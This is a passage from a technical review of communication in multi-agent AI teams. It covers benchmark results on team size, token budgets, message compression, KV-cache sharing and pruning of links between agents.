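This evidence is much weaker than the checksum and the logged calculation errors for distinguishing failed integration from missing messages, because an agent can come close to the right answer without all the facts. An agent that has heard from 28 of 100 teammates can often estimate an average well. For sorting, the partial score depends on the longest correctly ordered part of the list, so an agent that received a tenth of the data and sorted it perfectly would score about 10%.

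### When every agent must know the answer

The researchers count a run as successful only if every agent submits the right answer, but their published success rates give the average share of agents that were right. DeepSeek's pairs made 30 runs on the summary tasks and had a success rate of 85%, which is 25.5 runs, so a pair with one right answer must have counted as half a success.

Under this rule, one dissenting agent in a team of 100 lowers the score by one percentage point. But if a manager finds the right answer and tells nobody, the team scores 1%, although it has produced what its user wanted. Sending the answer to the other 99 agents takes 99 more messages or one broadcast. In the sorting task, every agent must write out the whole list, whereas in ordinary distributed sorting each machine can keep just one section.

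The strict definition also affects the failure counts. In one run, 97 of 100 agents submitted the same number, but the researchers recorded a failure to reach consensus. A user could have taken the majority's answer. Requiring every agent to be right therefore understates how often a team has found the answer, probably more so in large teams, which have more members to inform.

It does not explain all of the decline, however. DeepSeek's teams of 50 had a rate of 0% on tasks that needed data from other agents. No agent submitted a complete, correct answer to any of these tasks, so a designated reporter would also have failed them.

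### Teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams work closer to that of an office or a software company and graded one result per team. The latest version covers 260 configurations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of working. The five are single agents, independent agents whose outputs a program joins without comparing them, stars with a manager, complete graphs in which all agents debate, and hybrids that add links between workers to a star. Teams in this main comparison had at most four agents.

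The effect of adding agents varied widely between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Business software | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
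| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, one agent can study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations. Most of the gain did not depend on communication between agents, since independent agents already did 57% better than a single agent. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did any crafting.

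The researchers say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Dividing that figure by the number of turns shows how thinly each arrangement spread its budget:

| Arrangement | Average turns | Extra turns compared with one agent | Reasoning tokens per turn | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 667 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 421 | 37.0% |
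| Complete graph | 26.1 | 263% | 184 | 47.7% |
| Star | 27.7 | 285% | 173 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 108 | 45.2% |

Less compute per turn does not by itself explain the averages. Independent agents had more tokens per turn than any other team and did worst. Their outputs were never compared, so nobody could resolve contradictions or correct mistakes. The complete graph and the star matched the single agent while using about a quarter as many tokens per turn, which suggests that agents made up for some of the lost compute by checking one another's work.

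The budgets may not have been equal in every sense. The paper reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for stars, although their success rates were almost the same. By that measure, stars used about three times as many tokens. This is consistent with equal budgets if the researchers matched only reasoning tokens and the efficiency figure also counts the tokens that agents read.

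### How many agents the budget allows

To estimate the effect of team size, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns taken by a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With 4,800 reasoning tokens, ten agents would have about 31 tokens, or 23 words, per turn. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents.

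That limit depends on the budget, since with ten times as many tokens, ten agents would have about 306 per turn. The formula is also uncertain because the researchers fitted it to averages for the different arrangements. With three agents, a complete graph took more than twice as many turns as independent agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, well above the supposed limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from larger teams, and in star arrangements its returns diminished beyond five agents.

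The study provides little evidence that teams sent too few messages. In a statistical model of all 260 configurations, the number of messages per turn had no clear relationship with success. This result is also weak, because the researchers used one average message rate for each arrangement across all the tasks. Misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in stars, 3.2% in complete graphs and 12.4% in hybrids. More links between agents seem to have created new opportunities for error.

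Another test, on web research, varied the strength of the manager and the workers. In all three model families, stars with strong workers and a weak manager did better than stars with weak workers and a strong manager. If the manager's ability to combine reports were the main limit, a strong manager should have helped more. The agents' own searching may matter more in this task, while combining the results matters more in *Silo-Bench*.

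### Separating communication from extra samples

A team may beat a single agent simply because it makes more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates three ways to use computation: letting one agent think longer, drawing several answers and voting, and letting agents read one another's messages. Showing that a gain comes from communication requires comparing the team with agents that do not communicate and have at least as many tokens.

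His experiment with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, shows how much the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, one answer per question was right 40.8% of the time. Five agents that debated for three rounds reached 56.7%, an apparent gain of 15.9 points. But a vote among their first answers, before any debate, would have scored about 55.9%. A vote among 16 independent answers reached 58.1%, using about 14,000 tokens per question compared with 19,600 for the debate. Relative to that vote, the estimated effect of communication was a loss of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.5 to a gain of 3.5.

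A fair comparison needs more independent answers than the team has agents. If n agents talk for k rounds and read the others' latest messages, a run costs as much as this number of independent answers:

n × k + (k − 1) × n × (n − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call, and the prompt makes up the rest. With r = 0.2, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 23 independent calls, and ten agents use as many as 66.

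Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies containing 516 team configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those it did no better than a vote among several answers. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than voting or single agents on a matched budget. The sample is not representative, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one supplied 180 configurations. It also includes 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, so it is not fully independent support for their results.

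### Tokens left for each agent

*PACE* also contains a formula for what remains of a fixed budget when agents reread the whole conversation. If B is the total token budget, c the fixed prompt for each call and m the message length, each call has

B/(n × k) − c − n × (k − 1) × m/2

tokens left for reasoning. The first term divides the budget among n agents and k rounds. The last is the average cost of reading all earlier messages, including the agent's own. If the result is negative, the team cannot afford the discussion at all.

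With 100,000 tokens, three rounds and a 500-token prompt, the formula gives:

| Agents | Budget per call | Left with 300-token messages | Left with 100-token messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,667 | 15,567 | 15,967 |
| 5 | 6,667 | 4,667 | 5,667 |
| 10 | 3,333 | 0 | 1,833 |
| 15 | 2,222 | 0 | 222 |
| 20 | 1,667 | 0 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar constraint within a single context window, but here the limit is the team's total token budget. In small teams, most of the loss comes from dividing that budget. A single agent making one call would have 99,500 tokens, while five agents would have only 6,167 per call even if messages used no tokens. In larger teams, the tokens used to read messages become the deciding factor, and shorter messages can keep ten agents working. Raising the budget to a million tokens would leave ten agents nearly 30,000 per call with 300-token messages.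 The formula doesn't account for how much reasoning a task needs, so it shows when a team runs short of tokens but does not predict its accuracy.

### Facts that agents never mention

Communication can help more when agents hold different facts. In another experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five agents to choose among four candidates using ten criteria. All five knew the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also knew two of the other six. Together, the ten criteria favoured the right candidate. An agent relying only on its own information would choose wrongly.

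A single Llama agent with all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. With the facts divided, a vote among five agents scored 7.7% and a debate scored 18.2%, using about 23,600 tokens. Random guessing would have scored 25%. When the researcher replaced teammates' messages with messages about other cases, the score was 24.8%, so the debate's advantage over the vote does not show that agents used one another's facts.

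The agents failed to share facts as well as to integrate them. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 12 of the 200 cases. Length limits don't explain the omissions, since fewer than 1% of the calls reached them. Even in the 12 cases where all the facts were shared, the debate reached the right answer only a third of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that full disclosure alone would not have brought the team close to the single agent's 92.5%.

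Debate can also spread errors, as it did in the multiple-choice experiment. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The agents had the same information from the start, so the increase in agreement did not come from new evidence.

Shared errors also make the value of extra votes fairly predictable. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes a formula for a team's effective size, similar to the one given earlier for correlated votes, and fits it to teams of two, three and five agents. The fitted formula's predictions for larger teams had average errors of 5 to 12% for three families of open models and 27% for teams that mixed models.

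### What stronger models may change

All these studies used older models. *Silo-Bench* tested three open models from 2025. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5, Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. The main *PACE* experiments used a single small model. Current models probably make fewer checksum mistakes and forget fewer facts, so the exact team sizes at which these scores collapsed may no longer apply.

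Stronger models also leave less for a team to improve. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. On bug fixing and command-line work, this rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, though each combination had only 20 problems. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement and does not claim that it is universal. In one exception, on business software, a team connected as a complete graph did 5.6% better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

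Coordination can also fail when a team has little message traffic. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone, even though each had only one teammate's messages to read.

A team may not help even when a single agent scores poorly. On the largest *Silo-Bench* tasks, GPT-OSS did poorly alone and its teams did worse.

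## Shortening messages

For a team, compression means shortening each message while keeping what the receiver needs to act. Suppose a drone has photographed a square of sea and a teammate must decide whether to search that square. The photograph may take up a megabyte, but the teammate needs only one bit to decide. Image compression would use most of its bits on the waves, because it aims to let the receiver reproduce the picture.

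*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a message as sufficient if, once the receiver combines it with its own view, nothing else the sender knows would help to determine the receiver's best next action. What a message must contain therefore depends on the receiver. One bit is enough for a drone choosing where to search, but a rescue boat needs the survivors' position, and a drone that has already seen the square needs no message.

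### From a bandwidth limit to an entropy limit

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn what to leave out. An early method, IMAC, comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*. They first convert a limit on the channel into a limit on the messages:

1. A noiseless channel with a frequency range of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels carries at most 2B × log2 K bits a second.
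2. If the team sends f messages a second, each message can use 2B × log2 K / f bits on average.
3. The shortest possible encoding of a message takes, on average, about as many bits as its entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. The entropy must therefore stay below the figure in step 2.

With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and four signal levels, the channel carries 4,000 bits a second. If ten agents each send ten messages a second, they have 40 bits per message, and twenty agents sending at the same rate have 20. This limit applies to a message's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, so the message may be much longer before compression. A report that reads "nothing found" 99% of the time and "survivor found" otherwise has an entropy of only 0.08 bits.

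IMAC enforces the limit during training with the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. Each agent learns to maximise

reward − λ × I(H;M)

Here H is everything the agent has observed and received, M is its message, and I(H;M) is their mutual information. The weight λ (β in the paper) penalises each bit the message reveals about H, so training favours including a detail only if it raises the team's reward by more than the penalty. Mutual information is hard to compute, so IMAC penalises an upper bound on it, based on how far the messages depart from a fixed bell curve. A narrower curve forces the entropy down, and cutting its variance from 10 to 1 removes 1.66 bits per number in the message.

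The researchers tested IMAC on a task in which agents spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. With 3, 5 and 10 agents, it learned faster than three rival methods designed for limited bandwidth. In a chase with four predators and two prey, predators trained with IMAC scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. Agents did best with a variance of 1 and worse with either a narrower curve, which sets a stricter limit, or a wider one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the narrow curve removed useful information and the wide one let in noise.

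The experiments simulated the channel by shrinking the variance of the messages and did not transmit any bits. On a real radio, low entropy saves airtime only if the software encodes predictable values in fewer bits. If it sends every value as a 32-bit number, a predictable message takes as long to send as a surprising one.

### A separate path for messages

In many reinforcement learning architectures, an agent computes a list of numbers from its observations, uses the list to choose its action, and sends the same list to its teammates. If the list has 128 numbers and the channel has room for only eight, shrinking the list to fit gives teammates less information and leaves the agent only eight numbers for choosing its own action. Canesse and colleagues call this a double penalty. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, because a lower score might come from either loss.

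Their architecture, SLIM, keeps the two purposes apart:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a long list of numbers.
2. A second encoder condenses that list into a message of d numbers, which the agent broadcasts.
3. Each agent stores its own and its teammates' messages in a cache, labelled by sender and time step.
4. An attention mechanism weights the stored messages by relevance and combines them into a summary.
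5. The agent chooses its action from its own long list and the summary.

Shortening the message does not change the long list in step 5. An earlier method, TarMAC, also has a separate message path, but its messages arrive one time step late. A second round of messages can make up for the delay, but this doubles the bandwidth used.

Canesse and colleagues trained every method four times per task and budget. At the largest budget, β = 64, SLIM matched or beat the best rival on each task in the main comparison:

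| Task | Measure | Best rival | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy | Steps to reach the prey | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium | Steps to reach the prey | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy | Success rate | 85.8% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium | Success rate | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation | Reward | 0.64 | 0.81 |

In Predator-Prey, agents look for a prey that stays still, and they can see only nearby squares. In Navigation, each agent must reach its own goal without seeing the other agents.

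SLIM's performance declined little as the budget shrank. At β = 8, with messages an eighth as long, its agents needed 5.01 steps on the easy Predator-Prey grid and 13.1 on the medium one. In Traffic Junction, its success fell slightly at the tightest budgets. CommFormer, the method closest to SLIM on three of the five tasks, got much worse as messages shrank, and two older methods either scored lower throughout or collapsed early. TarMAC stayed fairly stable only in Navigation, where SLIM still did better.

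The cache helps when old messages contain information that current observations lack. If the prey cannot move, a report that a square was empty ten steps ago is still useful, and no agent has to resend it. At β = 8, removing the cache lengthened the search on the medium grid from 13.1 to 14.3 steps. In SHAPES, where agents look for differently coloured targets in an image, removing it raised the penalty by about half. The researchers switched the cache off for Traffic Junction and Navigation. In Predator-Prey, the cache stopped helping at very low budgets, perhaps because such short messages cannot distinguish places, times and senders.

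The cache uses memory to save bandwidth. After 100 steps, an agent in a team of 20 with eight-number messages has stored 16,000 numbers. These take up little memory on a computer, but the amount grows with the size of the team and the length of the task.

With 20 agents in Navigation, SLIM earned a reward of 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02, so SLIM can learn to coordinate a larger team. The researchers did not repeat the whole range of budgets at that size, so the result does not show how short that team's messages could be.

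### How short a text message can be

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) measures the effect of message length on teams of language models. It builds problems from contracts, lawsuits, company filings, medical papers and software. Each problem has a set of facts that are all necessary for the answer and together settle it. The facts are divided among the agents, and a coordinator questions the agents one at a time and makes the decision.

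Across eight models and 12 sources, teams with the facts divided among their agents succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that held all the facts. Their success rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in longer documents.

To test message length, the researchers gave 53 legal problems to teams running GPT-5.5. Each agent read its document, wrote a private note and then wrote a message of at most 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Success rose from 55.3% at 32 tokens to 78.6% at 128, and was 75.5% at 256. Separating the two sources of problems, and adding a smaller model, gives a less uniform picture. The following figures are averages over three lengths of private note:

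| Message budget | GPT-5.5, contracts | GPT-5.5, lawsuits | Qwen3-32B, contracts | Qwen3-32B, lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 76.4% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| 64 tokens | 72.2% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| 128 tokens | 77.8% | 79.3% | 86.1% | 3.4% |
| 256 tokens | 79.2% | 72.4% | 76.4% | 2.3% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain came from the lawsuits, where longer messages helped the team up to about 128 tokens. On contracts, 32 tokens worked almost as well as 256, even though the shortest budget cut messages off in about 93% of all GPT-5.5 runs. Qwen3-32B failed on the lawsuits at every length, so something other than message length was limiting it. With only 24 contract and 29 lawsuit problems, differences of several points, including the drop between 128 and 256 tokens, could be due to chance.

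If 128 tokens are enough, a manager with a window of 128,000 tokens has room for 1,000 messages, compared with 64 reports of 2,000 tokens. But irrelevant messages can make it harder for the manager to use what it receives. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave two agents all the facts and the others only background documents. The two informed agents wrote about 204 tokens between them, and the others wrote about 1,396. Removing the uninformed agents' messages before the final decision raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%. The experiment does not show whether the length of those messages or their misleading content had lowered the success rate.

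Asking for only what one needs can also fail. In the finance problems, the coordinator often asked narrow questions, and an agent that held several facts would report only the one requested. When one agent held nearly all the facts, replacing these questions with "It is your turn to contribute" raised success from 37.3% to 64.1%. A precise question works in the lookup problem described earlier because the asker knows which entry it needs, but these coordinators did not know what their teammates had.

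### When a complete message does not help

A message can contain everything relevant and still fail, because the receiver has to be able to use it. Xie and colleagues split the value of a message into a gain and a "protocol tax". The gain is the reduction in errors that the receiver could achieve if it used the message as well as its abilities allow. The tax is the error added by how it actually handles the message, for instance by misreading it or getting distracted. Whether a compressed message beats the sender's full context then depends on three quantities:

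advantage of compression = tax saved − information omitted − added difficulty of the compressed form

The last term can outweigh the first even when the message omits nothing. For example, a sender could replace a file name with the file's position in an alphabetical list. The position identifies the file exactly, but an agent that cannot work out the order does not know which file to open. Xie and colleagues construct a task on which a receiver provably makes no errors with the full context but does little better than a coin toss with a complete, compressed message.

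That proof shows what is possible, and the experiments give an idea of what happens in practice. A sender with 80 billion parameters saw the broader context and wrote up to 128 tokens to a receiver with 9 billion. The researchers scored whether the receiver's next step had both the right target and the right type of action:

| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Message from the large model | Message from a copy of the receiver |
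|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |

On ContextBench, the short message was far more useful than the full context, which was too much for the receiver to handle. On ToolSandbox and BFCL, the receiver already had nearly all the information it needed, and the large model's message made its performance worse. The task alone does not explain this harm, because accuracy on ToolSandbox rose from 80.3% to 100% when GPT-5.4 wrote the messages and GPT-4o-mini received them.

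These messages may have omitted something, so the drop on ToolSandbox does not prove that complete messages failed. A test that kept the target the same and changed only the message's encoding gives stronger evidence. The change lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on τ-bench, 6.0 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and had no effect on BFCL.

The researchers also gave the same stored messages to eight different receivers. GLM-5 identified the right target most often, 74.1% of the time, but got both the target and the action right only 38.2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found the target 73.2% of the time and nearly always chose the right action too. In a similar test, some models chose to read a file when the benchmark's correct answer was to edit it. Reading first may be harmless if the edit follows, so single-step scores can exaggerate the damage. Still, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received identical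 messages, and a larger budget would not have closed the gap between them.

Sending a message only when it seems worthwhile saves more tokens than shortening every message. On 300 steps from ContextBench, a selector that estimated the value of each message reached 73.7% accuracy with 1,735 tokens per step. Always sending messages reached 78.7% with 3,235 tokens per step, and never sending them reached 65.0% with 1,300.

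### Sending internal states instead of text

Language-model agents can also exchange the vectors their models compute internally. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long vector, and at every layer it stores further vectors for each token in a key-value cache. The cache lets the model continue a text without processing the earlier part again, so an agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

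Liu (2026) reviews 18 such methods in *Beyond tokens* and argues that they carry far more information per step than words. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while one vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 65,536. But those 65,536 bits are the space the vector takes up, and much of it may be of no use to the receiver. The same space would hold about 3,900 tokens, or 2,900 words, so on a limited link the fair comparison is between one vector and several pages of text.

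Caches are much larger. Consider a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token at each layer, and suppose an agent wants to pass on a text of 1,000 tokens:

| What the agent sends | Size | Time at 2 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 5 kilobytes | 0.02 s | 0.00004 s |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | 0.03 s | 0.00007 s |
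| The cache from one layer | 4.1 megabytes | 16 s | 0.03 s |
| The cache from all layers | 147 megabytes | 590 s | 1.2 s |

Sending the full cache takes about 30,000 times as much bandwidth as sending the text. What it can save is computation and time, because the sender does not have to write the message word by word and the receiver does not have to process it. Liu gives the condition for a net gain in speed:

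time saved > set-up time + size / link speed + time to convert the cache + time to insert it

Two agents on the same computer can easily meet this condition. Two drones that share a slow radio almost never will.

Much of the recent work tries to shrink the cache. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) builds on LatentMAS, in which a planner, critic, refiner and final judge pass their caches along a chain. The method keeps the parts of each prompt's cache that the agent attended to most while reasoning, and adds a small correction computed from the rest. It retained 9.9 to 20.2% of the prompts' cache and cut that traffic by a factor of 4.7. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, the better-performing version stayed within 3.4 points of full relay on eight of nine benchmarks. The exception was GPQA, a set of hard science questions, on which it scored 34.0% compared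 with 39.3% for full relay.

The timings in that study don't include the time needed to move data, because all four agents ran in one process. The traffic grows quickly with the length of the chain, because each agent except the last sends the next one its own cache and every cache it received. Four agents therefore transfer six caches in total, and 40 agents would transfer 780. Keeping a tenth of each cache would reduce these totals to the equivalent of 0.6 and 78 full caches.

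Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, send the cache from only one layer. To choose the layer, their method, KITE, records the receiver's internal states when it has the full cache, reruns it with one layer's cache at a time, and selects the layer that keeps those states closest to the full-cache run. They do this once per model, with 350 sample questions, and use the same layer for every task. Compared with sending all layers, KITE cut the data by a factor of 28 to 36, ran up to three times as fast, and raised accuracy by as much as 23.3 points. Its accuracy was similar to that of text messages overall and higher on several tasks.

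In the example above, one layer's cache would still be about 800 times as large as the text. The paper's comparison doesn't show this, because Zhang and colleagues measure a text message by the vectors the model looks up for its tokens, while a network only has to carry each token's ID in the vocabulary. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, this overstates the size of the text by a factor of about 3,900.

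In both studies every agent also received the question as text, so none of them held a private fact that the others needed. It is therefore less surprising that discarding most of the cache did little harm. The results are weak evidence about teams like those in *TeamGym*, where a missing fact can make the right answer impossible.

Passing caches also requires compatible models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to agents that run the same model for this reason. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a translator that takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for an earlier one called Cache-to-Cache. The translator is installed once, so its size does not measure the traffic between agents.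 When the two agents had different contexts, communicating through the translator was 8.5 times as fast as using text and improved two measures of answer quality by 7.5% and 23%. Users also need access to the internals of both models, which companies that offer a model only over the internet do not normally provide. People cannot read the messages, which makes errors and tampering harder to notice.

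A cache that keeps an entry for every token also takes up as much of the receiver's context window as the text would. For most teams, then, passing internal states saves computation but uses more bandwidth. It makes sense for copies of one model on the same machine or connected by a very fast network.

### How far shorter messages raise the limit

The benefit of compression depends on which limit the team has reached. Here are four limits calculated in earlier sections, before and after cutting the content of each message to a tenth, leaving out headers:

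| What limits the team | Largest team | With messages a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| A shared channel, with broadcasts | 125 | 1,250 |
| A shared channel, with a separate copy for each teammate | 11 | 35 |
| A manager's window of 128,000 tokens | 64 | 640 |
| A radio network that relays messages to random, distant partners | 156 | about 15,600 |

In each case, compression multiplies the limit on team size by a constant but does not change the growth law. If every agent sends a separate message to every other, each doubling of the team on the same channel requires cutting messages to about a quarter of their previous length.

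Messages cannot keep shrinking at that rate. They must contain what the receiver needs, and GPT-5.5's teams already lost accuracy on the lawsuits when messages fell from 128 tokens to 64. Packet headers also set a minimum size. If each robot sent ten messages a second on the 1-megabit channel from the earlier example, the team could not exceed 446 robots even if the messages were empty, because the headers alone would fill the channel.

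Merging messages on the way, as in the parity example, can change the growth law. This works only if the task needs a combined result rather than the individual reports, and the team has arranged who collects reports from whom.

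## Cutting links: who talks to whom

Sparsification means removing links or agents so that fewer pairs exchange messages. One form of it is deciding who collects reports from whom. A team that merges results as agents pass them along can work with few links, but it usually waits longer for the answer or gives one agent more to read.

### Sixty-four agents and the largest number

Suppose each of 64 agents holds a number, and all of them must learn the largest. If every agent sends its number to every other, the team sends 64 × 63 = 4,032 messages and finishes in one round.

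In pairwise doubling, the agents form pairs, swap numbers and keep the larger one. In the next round, each agent swaps with a member of another pair and then knows the largest of four numbers. The number of values compared doubles every round, so all 64 agents know the answer after six rounds. Each agent sends one message per round, for a total of 384.

In a star, 63 agents send their numbers to the centre, which sends the largest back to each of them. This takes 126 messages and two rounds, but the centre has to read 63 messages. A tree of pairs, which merges results as in the parity example, spreads the reading across the agents. The answer reaches one agent after six rounds, and sending it back along the same links takes six more.

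| Arrangement | Messages | Rounds | Most messages read by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 4,032 | 1 | 63 |
| Pairwise doubling | 384 | 6 | 6 |
| Star | 126 | 2 | 63 |
| Tree of pairs | 126 | 12 | 6 |
| Chain, there and back | 126 | 126 | 2 |

The best choice depends on what is scarce. If a round takes language-model agents 20 seconds, the star finishes in 40 seconds and the tree in four minutes. But if each message is a 2,000-token report, the centre of the star needs to fit 126,000 tokens in its context window. The tree avoids that, but errors build up through its layers. If all 64 agents can broadcast to one another on a shared radio channel, the complete graph and the star both need 64 transmissions, since the star uses 63 reports and one reply to everyone.

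Fewer links also make each message more important. In the complete graph, a lost message leaves one agent without one number. In pairwise doubling, if a message is lost in the first round, 32 agents never receive the sender's number, and they get the wrong answer if it was the largest. If the centre of a star fails, no agent gets an answer.

If every agent needs all 64 numbers, each lacks 63, so the team must deliver 4,032 numbers whatever its topology. In pairwise doubling, the messages grow from one number in the first round to 32 in the sixth. In the star, the centre has to send 63 numbers to each of the others. Fewer links still save packet headers. With four bytes per number and 28 bytes of headers per message, the complete graph sends 129 kilobytes, pairwise doubling 27 and the star 20. If the agents exchange reports of several kilobytes instead, the saving in headers is a very small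 share of the traffic.

### Sending a message only when it matters

Agents can also keep all their links and use them only when they have something worth sending. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, gave each agent a gate, a small part of its neural network that decides whether to send the current message. Their method, Gated-ACML, trains the gate in four steps:

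1. The team trains with every gate open. Meanwhile a separate network, the critic, learns to predict the team's future reward from all the agents' observations and actions.
2. For a given observation, the agent works out which action it would choose with communication and which it would choose without.
3. The critic estimates the future reward for both actions, assuming that the teammates act the same way in either case.
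4. If communication adds more than a threshold T, the correct decision is to send. The gate learns to predict this decision from the agent's own observation.

After training, the agents no longer need the critic, and each gate decides alone. To remove a chosen share of the messages, the researchers rank the recent differences from step 3 and set T at the corresponding position. They tried this on a network-routing task in which agents divide data flows among several paths so that no connection becomes overloaded. These are the results for the smallest network:

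| Messages removed | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| 12% | +8.5% |
| 24% | +13.6% |
| 28% | +4.9% |
| 67% | −9.3% |
| 79% | −14.0% |
| 87% | −18.6% |
| 100% | −59.4% |

Light pruning helped, which Mao and colleagues attributed to the removal of noisy messages that had been disturbing the agents. None of the methods they tested could handle the task in the largest network. There, the critic's estimates were useless as training signals, and the gates sent an almost random share of the messages.

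At a simulated junction with 16 cars, a threshold that adapted during training cut messages to 26% and raised the reward. The cars cleared the junction in 48.6 steps instead of 66.4, but had 11.3 collisions instead of 7.2. The reward rose because it penalises long delays more heavily than collisions, so the higher reward doesn't show that the cars communicated enough to drive safely. The remaining messages were concentrated around the junction, so the average of 26% understates the capacity a channel needs when many cars send at once.

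The comparison in step 3 also misses what a message is worth to the teammates who receive it, because it changes only the sender's action. A drone that has found a survivor may not need to change course, but the other drones need to know about it.

### Why gates stay open in cooperative teams

An earlier method, IC3Net, has gates with no threshold. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, trained them by reward alone. In their version of Predator-Prey, each predator that reached the prey earned a reward at every step. The researchers varied how this reward depended on the number of predators at the prey:

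| Version of the task | Reward per step, alone at the prey | Reward per step, with three at the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.017 |

In the cooperative version, the gates stayed open almost all the time. A predator gains when others find the prey and loses nothing by sending messages, so it has no reason to close its gate. The same reasoning applies when all agents receive one shared reward. In the competitive version, predators rarely communicated and stopped once they had reached the prey. Singh and colleagues recommend fixing the gates open in cooperative tasks because this speeds up training. Their gates respond to conflicts of interest and do little to save bandwidth.

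If each message instead lowers the reward by a fixed penalty, sending benefits the agents only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares IC3Net with ECNet, which is trained with such a penalty. On a task with a sender and a receiver, the best version of ECNet performed about as well with fewer than 7 messages as IC3Net did with over 50. *When to Communicate* (2026) objects instead that IC3Net's gate is a black box with no explicit measure of uncertainty or of disagreement between agents' beliefs.

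### Scoring the links of a language-model team

In a team of language models, a link from one agent to another means the first agent's output goes into the second agent's prompt. Several programs, such as G-Designer, generate a set of links for each question. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) look for unnecessary links and agents in the resulting graphs.

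A link's score comes from running the team five times with the link and five times with its message blocked. The drop in the share of correct answers counts for 80% of the score. The increase in the entropy of the final answers, which measures how much they vary, counts for the other 20%. Suppose the team is right in four of five runs with the link. Without it, the team gives two right answers, two identical wrong ones and one other wrong one. The link then scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.39. A link scores zero if blocking it neither lowers the share of correct answers nor makes the answers vary more.

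The method keeps the highest-scoring links and removes the agents whose links matter least, but never the agent that gives the final answer. Repeating all these runs for every new question would take far more computation than the pruning saves, so Li and colleagues scored the links for 40 questions per benchmark and trained a small network to predict which links and agents to keep.

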